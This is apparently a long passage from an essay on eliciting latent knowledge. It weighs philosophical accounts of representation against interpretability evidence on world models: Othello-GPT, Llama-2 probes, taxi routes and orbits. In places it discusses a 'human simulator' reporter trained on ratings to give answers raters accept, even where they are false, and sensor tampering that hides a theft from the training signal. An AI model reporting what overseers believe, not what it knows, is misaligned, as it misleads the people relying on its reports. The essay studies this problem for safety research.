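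If the predictor's internal structure matches the world's, a reporter trained on easy questions might also answer hard ones. Suppose the reporter practises on clumsy burglaries and learns to find the thief on the predictor's internal floor plan. It could then find the thief on the same plan during a burglary that nobody understands. If the predictor had only separate indicators, practice with some of them would teach the reporter nothing about the rest. Structure alone wouldn't make the reporter honest, though, because the predictor might also contain a floor plan of where people believe the thief is, and the reporter could learn to read that one instead.

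A map can also show what would happen if things were different, as the railway map does when the passenger crosses out Birch. The seventh sign also involves a counterfactual, but the researchers make the comparison, by asking what the model's loss would have been if another answer had been right. A model could pass that test without being able to work out the consequences of anything.

Another criterion is that a system can use the structure when the thing it represents is absent. The SmartVault's predictor needs to do this when it assesses a plan that nobody has carried out. An indicator can help if it responds to a familiar pattern of commands, but the search tries many sequences, and the dangerous ones may combine commands in ways that never came up in training. With a working model of the vault, the predictor could follow the effects of each command in turn.

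None of this makes structure necessary for a narrow question such as whether the camera is frozen. Structure does help with the word "robustly" in the sixth sign. If the predictor derives a number from a model of how the camera works, there is some reason to expect the number to keep tracking the camera's state when a thief tries something new, whereas there is none if it tracks that state only because the two went together in the training footage.

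### Whether maps differ in kind from indicators

All this assumes a real difference between a map and a collection of indicators, which philosophers disagree about. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey challenged theorists to say what a state does in a system that makes it a representation and not just another link in a chain of causes. He called this the job description challenge. He thought maps meet it because the system uses them as stand-ins for something else, while indicators, which he called receptors, only switch on and cause whatever comes next. Yetman cites Ramsey's later complaint that researchers now call almost any state between a neural network's input and output a representation, so that calling a state one explains nothing.

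Gładziejewski and Miłkowski agree with Ramsey, and their thermostat example shows why. The thermostat works as long as each temperature bends the strip into a different shape, no matter how the shapes relate to one another. In *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016), Gładziejewski gives four conditions that a structural representation must meet. Its structure must model the thing represented, and it must guide action. It must also be detachable, so that a system can use it without being in contact with the thing. Finally, it must let the system discover its own errors, as passengers do when they arrive at Cedar and find no track to Dale.

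Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, considers this the most demanding account available and argues that some receptors have all these features. Since receptors are mere causal mediators, he concludes that structural representations are too. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) also deny that receptors and structural representations differ in kind.

Their position is easier to accept if we consider a thermostat that adjusts the furnace instead of only switching it on and off. It compares the strip's current shape with its shape at 20 °C, and the greater the difference, the more fuel the furnace burns. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 10 °C was closer to the target shape than its shape at 19 °C, the furnace would burn less fuel at 10 °C than at 19 °C. Relations among the shapes therefore affect what this thermostat does, and its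 success depends on how well they match relations among temperatures. The strip meets Williams's two conditions and counts as a very simple map.

That looks like a difference of degree. It doesn't follow that maps aren't representations, because one could reverse Facchin's argument and conclude that some receptors do represent. The improved thermostat is still not much like a floor plan. It has a single line of temperatures with one use, and it couldn't be used to answer 4,750 questions. For latent knowledge, these practical differences matter more than whether there is a sharp boundary between the two.

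### Generative models

A second argument by Facchin bears directly on the predictor. A generative model is a model of how hidden causes produce the data a system receives. Some theories of the brain hold that it perceives by working backwards through such a model, from signals to their likely causes. The predictor is also a generative model. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that uses the actions and the earlier footage to sample a possible hidden state, then generates the later footage from that state. The reporter answers questions by reading the hidden state.

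Philosophers often assume that generative models represent their targets by resembling them in structure. In *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?*, Facchin (2021) argues that what he considers the only existing argument for this assumption fails. He tries several others and finds them unconvincing too. He concludes only that the assumption currently lacks adequate justification, which leaves open whether it is true.

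Gładziejewski, by contrast, argues that the models in these theories of the brain have all four of his features. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* builds on his account and argues that the approach also fits ideas about content implicit in theories of unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labelled answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a structural representation inside a predictive model, but a theory of how networks learn doesn't show what a particular network has learned.

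The frozen camera example shows why a justification is needed. The predictor's Bayes net had variables for the camera and the diamond, and it gave a 98.1% chance that the picture would show a diamond. A lookup table that listed 98.1% for those commands would make the same forecast, but nothing in it would correspond to a camera or a diamond. No table could cover every possible plan, so a real predictor must use a more compact method. But there may be many compact methods that forecast well, and only some of them involve states related to one another as the camera, the diamond and the picture are.

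Christiano and colleagues put that structure into their test case by hand, so Facchin's doubt doesn't arise there. In a trained predictor, researchers would have to find the states that correspond to the camera and the picture, alter the link between them, and check whether the forecast changed as it should.

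## Whether a model tracks the world or only its data

Even if researchers found a map-like structure in a trained predictor and showed that its forecasts relied on it, the structure might be useful only because it matches patterns in the footage. Burglaries leave patterns in the footage, so a structure that matches burglaries will usually match those patterns too. The predictor gets information about the vault only through the camera.

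A language model that takes in only text raises the same problem. People who live in the world wrote the text, so its patterns reflect the world's. In both cases, the question is whether the network uses the structure because it matches the world or because it matches the data that the world produced. The difference matters when somebody tampers with the camera, because the data then no longer matches the world.

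### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argued that text alone is not enough to learn meaning, using a thought experiment that Williams retells. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how B would respond to A. One day it breaks the connection and answers A itself. Its answers look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the word "coconut" to the object.

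*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a further twist in which one of the islanders invents a catapult and talks about it. Catapults are new to the conversation, so the octopus supposedly can't understand what one is or predict how it works. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

The argument is most convincing if a state can represent coconuts only through some causal or informational link to them. Søgaard (2023) replies by appealing to structural correspondence. On this account, the octopus's states for "coconut", "palm" and "beach" might stand for those things if the states are related to one another as the things are, just as a map can stand for a city its owner has never visited.

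There is some evidence of such correspondences. Williams cites Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models, although the overall match with human colour perception was modest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes. The model could then pair names for blues with the right codes.

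Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Even so, they find it unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult. They add that the octopus argument doesn't apply to models that take in pictures as well as text. But the SmartVault's predictor takes in pictures, and it is still unclear whether it tracks the diamond or only what the camera shows.

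Williams accepts that structure could connect a text-only model to the world, but he offers another explanation for matches like these. People use "turquoise" and "navy" partly according to how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words may have much the same structure as the colours. A model might succeed because its states match those statistics, in which case the match with the colours would be a side effect.

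### What training reinforces

Williams, following Shea, defines success by the history that gave a system its habits. A frog snaps at small black flying things because such things have usually been flies, which are nutritious. If it catches one that isn't food, it has failed, even though it snapped at the usual kind of thing. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

Next-token training favours the most probable text, even when it is false. When models are trained on human ratings, people often judge how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are, and a separate network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Williams argues that the meaning of an answer then helps determine whether training reinforces it, so a model's task can include getting facts right.

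He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while few people hear the news, and nobody retrains the model, so it still gives "Warsaw" as the capital. This answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people would write, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Two models could reach this answer by similar internal steps that differ in content because the models were trained differently.

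A model trained to predict the next token could still represent the world. Williams imagines one that works out a country's real capital and then adjusts its answer to suit a writer who is bad at geography. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. But a model might also go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because the words occur together, so we can't tell which structure it uses from its task alone.

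### Whether ratings reward truth

Williams is right that ratings depend on what an answer means, but it doesn't follow that they depend on whether it is true. A rater marks an answer down if they believe it is false, so the facts affect the rating only through the rater's beliefs. If people rate the model's answers before they hear about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków", so the ratings will reinforce the same mistake that next-token training does.

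A frog that swallows something inedible gets no food, however much the thing looked like a fly, but a model that gives a false answer gets the full reward as long as the rater believes it. By Shea's standard, training has reinforced answers that raters accept, and the human simulator is very good at producing those. A reporter's history of high ratings therefore can't show that its task is to tell the truth.

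Williams could reply that truth still helps explain the ratings, since people usually believe things because they are true. The reply is fair for questions people can check, and raters who looked up each answer would tie the reward more closely to the facts. But the direct translator and the human simulator differ only on questions that nobody can look up.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Place and time make good test cases because the right answers are numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures through the pretrained Llama-2 language models. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude or the year each person died. They did the same with places in the United States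 and New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training, using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0.

| What the probe predicted | Smallest model (7 billion weights) | Largest model (70 billion weights) |
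|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high score could be misleading. The activations might contain only a separate marker for each country. A probe could then learn the coordinates for each marker and put every French town in the middle of France. The model would represent which country a town is in, and the map would exist only in the probe.

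To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then asked the probe to locate places there. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to get the country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geography itself, since markers for larger regions could produce a similar result.

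They also tested whether a model uses such information. In the smallest model, they found a single unit whose activation correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19". Setting the unit to different values changed the decade the model predicted. Setting certain other units to zero sharply raised the loss in some passages. Zeroing one of them made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" in a passage that called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. So the model uses these units at least sometimes, but they may be useful because they match history and geography or because they match how people write about those subjects.

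### How much of the map is in the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated some of these tests using static word vectors instead of a language model. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers that records which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

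Those scores are well below Llama-2's, but an average of word vectors is the same for two people who share a name. With vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, Barenholtz matched the smallest Llama-2 model on year of death. On location, the article vectors only matched Pythia-2.8B, a weaker language model. The language models' advantage over word vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered them poorly, which one would not expect if the activations contained a detailed map. Barenholtz tested only probes, so the unit that changed the predicted decade is still evidence that the model uses this information.

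There is also a mathematical reason why word counts contain so much geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, consider words whose chance of appearing together depends only on how far apart the things they name are:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(dᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is how often word i appears, Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other, and dᵢⱼ is the distance in space or time between the things the words name. C is a function of that distance and falls roughly exponentially for months and historical years. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such counts have a matching geometry. For the months, the two main coordinates of month m are proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12). The months therefore lie on a circle, with 30 degrees between neighbours, although the calculation uses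 only word counts.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle of months survived in vectors of moderate length. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear near each month. The structure in the words comes from a structure in the world, and a model that learns one will learn a good deal of the other. It remains unclear whether the model's success depends on the structure in the words or the one in the world.

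### Moving cities inside a model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to find out by changing a model's internal representation of where a city is. They gave GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, prompts that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". They used a probe to change the activation for the city in 80 small steps, so that the location the probe read from it moved towards or away from the city's true location. The later layers then processed the changed activation.

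Moving cities away from their true locations cut the model's accuracy almost to zero. The score from which the model computes the right country's probability fell by 9.25 on average, which would divide the odds of that answer by about 10,000 if the other scores stayed the same. Moving cities towards their true locations raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best.

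That may be so, but the large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80 steps in the wrong direction might ruin an activation for any purpose. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help, but Chen and colleagues report one only for a separate experiment, where random changes made no difference. In that experiment, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then moved the activation for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. This raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered Japan's, though not by enough to change its answer. That result is better evidence of a map than a general collapse would be, but it appears in a classifier the researchers added rather than in the model's own output.

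Williams thinks Chen and colleagues should have measured GPT-Neo's success by how probable its answers were, rather than whether they were true, because the model had no training on human ratings. He also objects that they varied only the match with real geography, so the match with word statistics might matter as much or more. Barenholtz's results make this worry more serious, because if word vectors already contain rough coordinates, moving a city away from its true location probably also moves it away from the words that usually surround it.

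Williams proposes making two separate adjustments to a layer's geometry, one to fit the world better and one to fit word statistics better, and comparing their effects on the model's success. This requires cases where the world and the word statistics differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital. The first adjustment would strengthen the link between Australia and Canberra, and the second the link between Australia and Sydney. If a next-token model relies on real capitals to predict text, the first adjustment should improve its predictions more.

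For a model trained on ratings, Williams would measure whether the answers became more truthful. Raters' acceptance of the answers would also be worth measuring, because training rewarded it.

This is a good design, but its result would depend on which word statistics the researchers chose. The simplest are counts of neighbouring words, but a model can also learn from sentences such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The more of these statistics the researchers include, the more closely the statistics will match the world, and the fewer cases will remain where the two differ. The experiment could show that a model uses more than loose associations between words. It couldn't show whether the model tracks the world or everything people have written about it, except where that writing is wrong or incomplete.

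### A screen that rips

Footage can also be wrong or leave out what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a screen showing the camera a fake scene later rips. In this version, with invented details and numbers, there are 1,000 clips. In each, a thief blocks the camera's view with a screen that has a picture of the diamond on it and takes the real diamond. The screen stays intact in 950 clips and rips in the other 50, revealing the empty pedestal behind it.

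The predictor gives the screen ripping a probability of 0.05. Its internal state for whether the diamond is on the pedestal is set to "gone", so it gives an empty pedestal a probability of 0.98 if the screen rips. Researchers then change only this state, to "present", and that probability falls to 0.02. As before, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the picture that appeared.

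| What the camera shows | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact screen (950 clips) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Rip and empty pedestal (50 clips) | 0.049 | 0.001 | 4.35 bits | 9.97 bits |

The edit adds about 5.6 bits to the loss in the 50 clips with a rip and nothing in the other 950. The change in each group is more informative than the average over all 1,000 clips, which rises by only 0.28 bits and might lead researchers to decide that the state hardly matters. Editing a state that represents the picture on the screen would instead raise the loss in the 950 clips where the screen stays intact. Editing a state that represents what people believe about the diamond would not raise the loss in either group, as long as nobody in the footage acts on the belief.

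This doesn't quite prove that the state stands for the diamond, because the table would look the same if the state stood for something narrower, such as what a rip in a screen usually reveals. Researchers could check whether the edit also changes other forecasts, such as what a second camera will show as the thief leaves, or what the first camera will show once a guard takes the screen down. If a single edit changes all of these in the right way, the simpler explanation is that the state tracks the diamond rather than several unrelated patterns in the footage.

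### When tampering is perfect

If the screen rips and reveals the tampering in a fraction p of the clips, the edit raises the average loss by p × log₂(0.98/0.02), or about 5.6p bits. For one rip in 1,000 clips, that is about 0.006 bits. If no screen ever rips and the theft leaves no other trace in the footage, the predictor does equally well whether or not its state matches the diamond, so the match isn't success-relevant in these clips.

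As with the frozen camera, the seventh sign of knowledge is then present for the tampering but not for the diamond. The same is true of the fifth sign, because the best forecast depends on whether there is a screen, not on where the diamond is.

The seventh sign gives an odd result even when some screens rip. Read literally, it is present for the theft only in the 50 clips where the screen rips. But the predictor makes its forecast before anyone can tell which clips those are, and its internal state could be identical in all 1,000, so it would be strange if it knew about the theft only when the screen later ripped. Averaging over every outcome that might follow the same plan would remove the oddity, but the advantage would then be 0.28 bits, which is hardly the "much lower" loss that the sign requires.

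Williams's approach allows for a different verdict. Suppose most of the training footage came from a camera with a clear view. Training then shaped the state on clips where the diamond's position affected the picture, so the state's function may be to track the diamond. It could keep that function even when a screen completely hides the diamond from the camera. But a state can represent the diamond and be wrong about it, and the loss would not correct such a mistake in clips with the screen. The state would be accurate only if whatever tracks the diamond in ordinary burglaries kept working after the screen went up. That is plausible if the predictor follows the thief's movements step by step, but much less plausible if it relies on familiar patterns in the footage.

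The predictor is still in a better position than the language model is after Poland moves its capital. If nobody has written about the move, a text-only model has no evidence of it. The predictor receives the commands that let the thief in, so it could at least infer that the diamond is gone.

More cameras would help, because one of them might show the theft, and the training loss would then depend on the diamond again. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. They think sophisticated enough plans might fool every sensor, and they consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own AI.

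## Evidence that networks build and use world models

A world model is an internal structure that corresponds to part of the world and that a network uses to predict or act. To look for one, researchers compare a network's internal states with facts about the world, then change the states and see whether the output changes. They can't check a network's representation of the diamond this way if nobody knows where the diamond is. Board games, street maps and orbits are easier to study because a short program can compute the facts about them.

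### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, each naming a square such as E3, without the rules or any sign that there was a board.

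After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. So the board can be read accurately from the trained network's activations, at least by a probe that can do some computing of its own.

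To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's N most likely moves, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. Measured against the changed board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. When they repeated the test on boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

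This is good evidence of causal sensitivity, and it comes close to showing success relevance too. Changing one square changes the correct set of moves by nearly three, so a network whose internal board is wrong about one square will make roughly that many mistakes in the real game. The impossible boards can't have appeared in training, so a stored list of familiar positions wouldn't explain the result.

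Is it a map, though? Sixty-four separate readings look more like the control panel with its lamps. But a move is legal only if the right discs lie in a line, so the later layers have to combine the readings according to where the squares are. That is a use of relations, which the lamps alone don't support. (Li and colleagues also plotted the probes' weights and found something like the grid of the board. A jumbled grid appeared even for the untrained network, so the plot is weak evidence.)

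Othello is a favourable case for learning a world model because the legal moves always depend on the board, so training continually corrects the network's representation of the board. In the SmartVault, training corrects the predictor's representation of the diamond only when the footage contains evidence about it.

### Mine and yours

The extra layer in the probes raised doubt, because a more powerful probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes were enough once the labels were changed. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the labels "black" and "white" to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours", defined relative to the player about to move.

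Simple arithmetic shows why the labels make such a difference. A disc can be coded as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white. Multiplying the two numbers gives the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add weighted inputs, so it can't do this multiplication, but a probe with an extra layer can.

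Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The network made 0.10 errors on average when they changed a disc's owner this way, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with 2.73. The result doesn't seem to be specific to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

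If the network computes legal moves from its representation of the board, the full board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. It usually does in the first half of the game, but from about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves and uses them in parallel.

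Othello-GPT has only 8 layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network can't work out the board for a whole game by updating it after each move, as a person would. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found "bags of heuristics" inside a network trained on Othello, meaning many rough rules instead of one general procedure. One such rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 and C4 probably belong to that player now. The rule wouldn't apply to the same pattern one row down, and other rules would have to correct it when it was wrong.

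A network that pieces together its board from many local rules can still have a world model, provided that the representation matches the real board and the network uses it. But local rules make some mistakes more likely. A general procedure would handle an unusual position as well as a common one, whereas local rules may fail wherever the training games gave the network no reason to learn the right ones.

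### Taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for failures of this kind on the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the streets' effective lengths, and a third on random walks.

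When Vafa and colleagues gave the networks pairs of places not seen together in training, between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. The same kinds of evidence first suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board internally.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that making legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 discs each, until every column is full. A program that gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

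Their own tests cover more of the route ahead. Suppose two opening stretches of a route, s₁ and s₂, end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Let L(s) be the set of all valid ways to continue after s. Then L(s₁) = L(s₂), since the streets ahead don't depend on how the driver got there. (On the railway, a passenger at Birch has the same onward journeys whether they came from Alder or from Cedar.) The compression score is roughly the share of such pairs for which the network allows the same continuations after both openings, so a perfect map would score 1.

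Vafa and colleagues also forced detours on the networks, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another valid turn picked at random.

| What the network learned from | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
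| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The compression score is strict. A pair of openings fails if the network allows even a single continuation after one but not the other, so a mostly accurate map could still score badly. To check for this, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. For the network trained on random wanderings, the map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. They then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own, and drew a map from those. This map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes in using an accurate map don't fully explain the network's errors.

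The networks trained on shortest routes are a good example of indication without structural representation. The probe shows that some internal state indicates the driver's current intersection quite reliably, but the detours show that the networks represent the streets between intersections wrongly or not at all.

A network trained on shortest routes could predict them well without learning the street layout. Drivers on these routes never make a wrong turn, so being wrong about what to do after one did not hurt the network's predictions. The network trained on random wanderings, which arrive at each intersection from all sides and leave it in all directions, handled detours far better.

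Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on random games and another on championship games between people, who avoid most legal moves because they are bad. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and that it broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

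They found gaps in language models too. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved all their puzzles about seating three people in three seats, yet scored 0.21 for compression. Newer models may well do better, but solving the puzzles evidently didn't require one consistent picture of the seats.

### Orbits

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its position predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

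They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had been working with forces all along, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The right formula is

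F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. The same procedure found the right law when they applied it to a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The question itself may partly explain this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its acceleration is the force divided by that mass, so the mass cancels out. A light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path, provided that both are much lighter than the sun. Tracking a planet's mass would therefore have helped the network little, and the force nearly lacks the fifth sign on the list by Christiano and colleagues, that the thing matters to the model's task.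 This doesn't explain the missing r², because distance does affect the path.

How could the network predict so well without the law? Newton's way of predicting needs only the last two positions and the pull of the sun. If x(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short interval, then approximately

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration, which points towards the sun and has size GM/r² for a sun of mass M. But there is another way. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. One can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and follow it round.

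Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that similar networks can learn either method. They first identified a flaw in the original design by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, without indicating which bins were close together. Even after extensive training, the best linear prediction of the coordinates from the tokens' internal vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Such imprecise locations would make it hard for the network to compute distances, and harder still to compute forces.

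Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates, and added noise to the inputs during training to make the networks less sensitive to their own errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With 2 positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

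The networks that seemed to fit ellipses also made better predictions over long stretches, because their method was less sensitive to noise. So training for lower loss doesn't necessarily lead a network to the deeper explanation. Liu and colleagues established a match using probes, but they didn't test causal sensitivity by editing the networks' representations of the force or the ellipse to see whether the predictions changed.

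They treat fitting ellipses as mere curve-fitting. As a verdict on representation, that seems too harsh to me, since planets do move in ellipses and an internal ellipse corresponds to something in the world.

If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's equation could still predict the planet's path, but the old ellipse could not.

### Position on a curve

The company Goodfire has studied a small network that predicts pictures, as the SmartVault's predictor does. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulated car in a valley. The network receives the car's current state and a command to accelerate left or right, and predicts the next picture. When the researchers plotted the network's activations for pictures with the car in different places, the points formed a curve, with neighbouring positions of the car next to each other along it.

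They fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved an activation along it, and the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. The match and the causal sensitivity both concern the same relation, the order of positions along the hill. The map is very simple and the car is visible in the pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden things. But it is a reason to distrust edits that move activations too far in a straight line, such as the 80 steps by which Chen and colleagues moved cities inside GPT-Neo.

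A world model should also be useful for anticipating future states. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Othello-GPT could in principle work out the board with certainty, but the SmartVault's predictor often can't determine the diamond's state that reliably, so at best it could track probabilities.

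Suppose a hidden switch is at A or B, and a machine prints a 1 or a 0 every minute. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 if the switch is at A and 0.2 if it is at B. After each print, the switch moves to the other position with probability 0.1. Let b be an observer's probability that the switch is at A. After a 1, Bayes' rule gives

b′ = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.2(1 − b))

and allowing for the switch to move gives 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′). An observer who starts at 0.5 goes to 0.82 after a 1, and then to 0.75 because the switch may have moved. A second 1 would take them to 0.85, and a 0 would take them down to 0.32. Each history of prints therefore leads to a point on the line between 0 and 1.

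With three hidden states, the observer has three probabilities that add up to 1, so each history corresponds to a point in a triangle. For some processes, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer to predict the output of such a process. They looked for a two-dimensional projection of its activations that matched the triangle, and found nearly the same fractal. The match was closer when the loss was lower.

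The match is unusually detailed, and nobody gave the network the hidden states or the triangle. The link with the loss is weak evidence of success relevance, but it is only a correlation. Showing causal sensitivity would require editing activations to move them from one point of the triangle to another.

The result also helps explain which distinctions prediction requires. Two beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones, so a good predictor has to distinguish them now. It doesn't need to distinguish two hidden states that would produce the same symbols forever. For the SmartVault's predictor, "stolen" and "safe" are such states whenever a theft leaves no trace in the footage.

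### Models recovered from behaviour

Richens and colleagues (2025) argue for world models by proving a theorem about agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals, without examining a network's internals. The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent must also be able to pursue long chains of subgoals and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. Under these assumptions, someone can estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices alone, and the estimates improve as the agent handles longer chains of subgoals.

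For example, suppose an agent can push a door that opens with the same probability each time. We let the agent choose between two goals, either of which we would accept: over 100 pushes, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. We set up the task so that the agent's first action reveals its choice. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" for every k from 70 on, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

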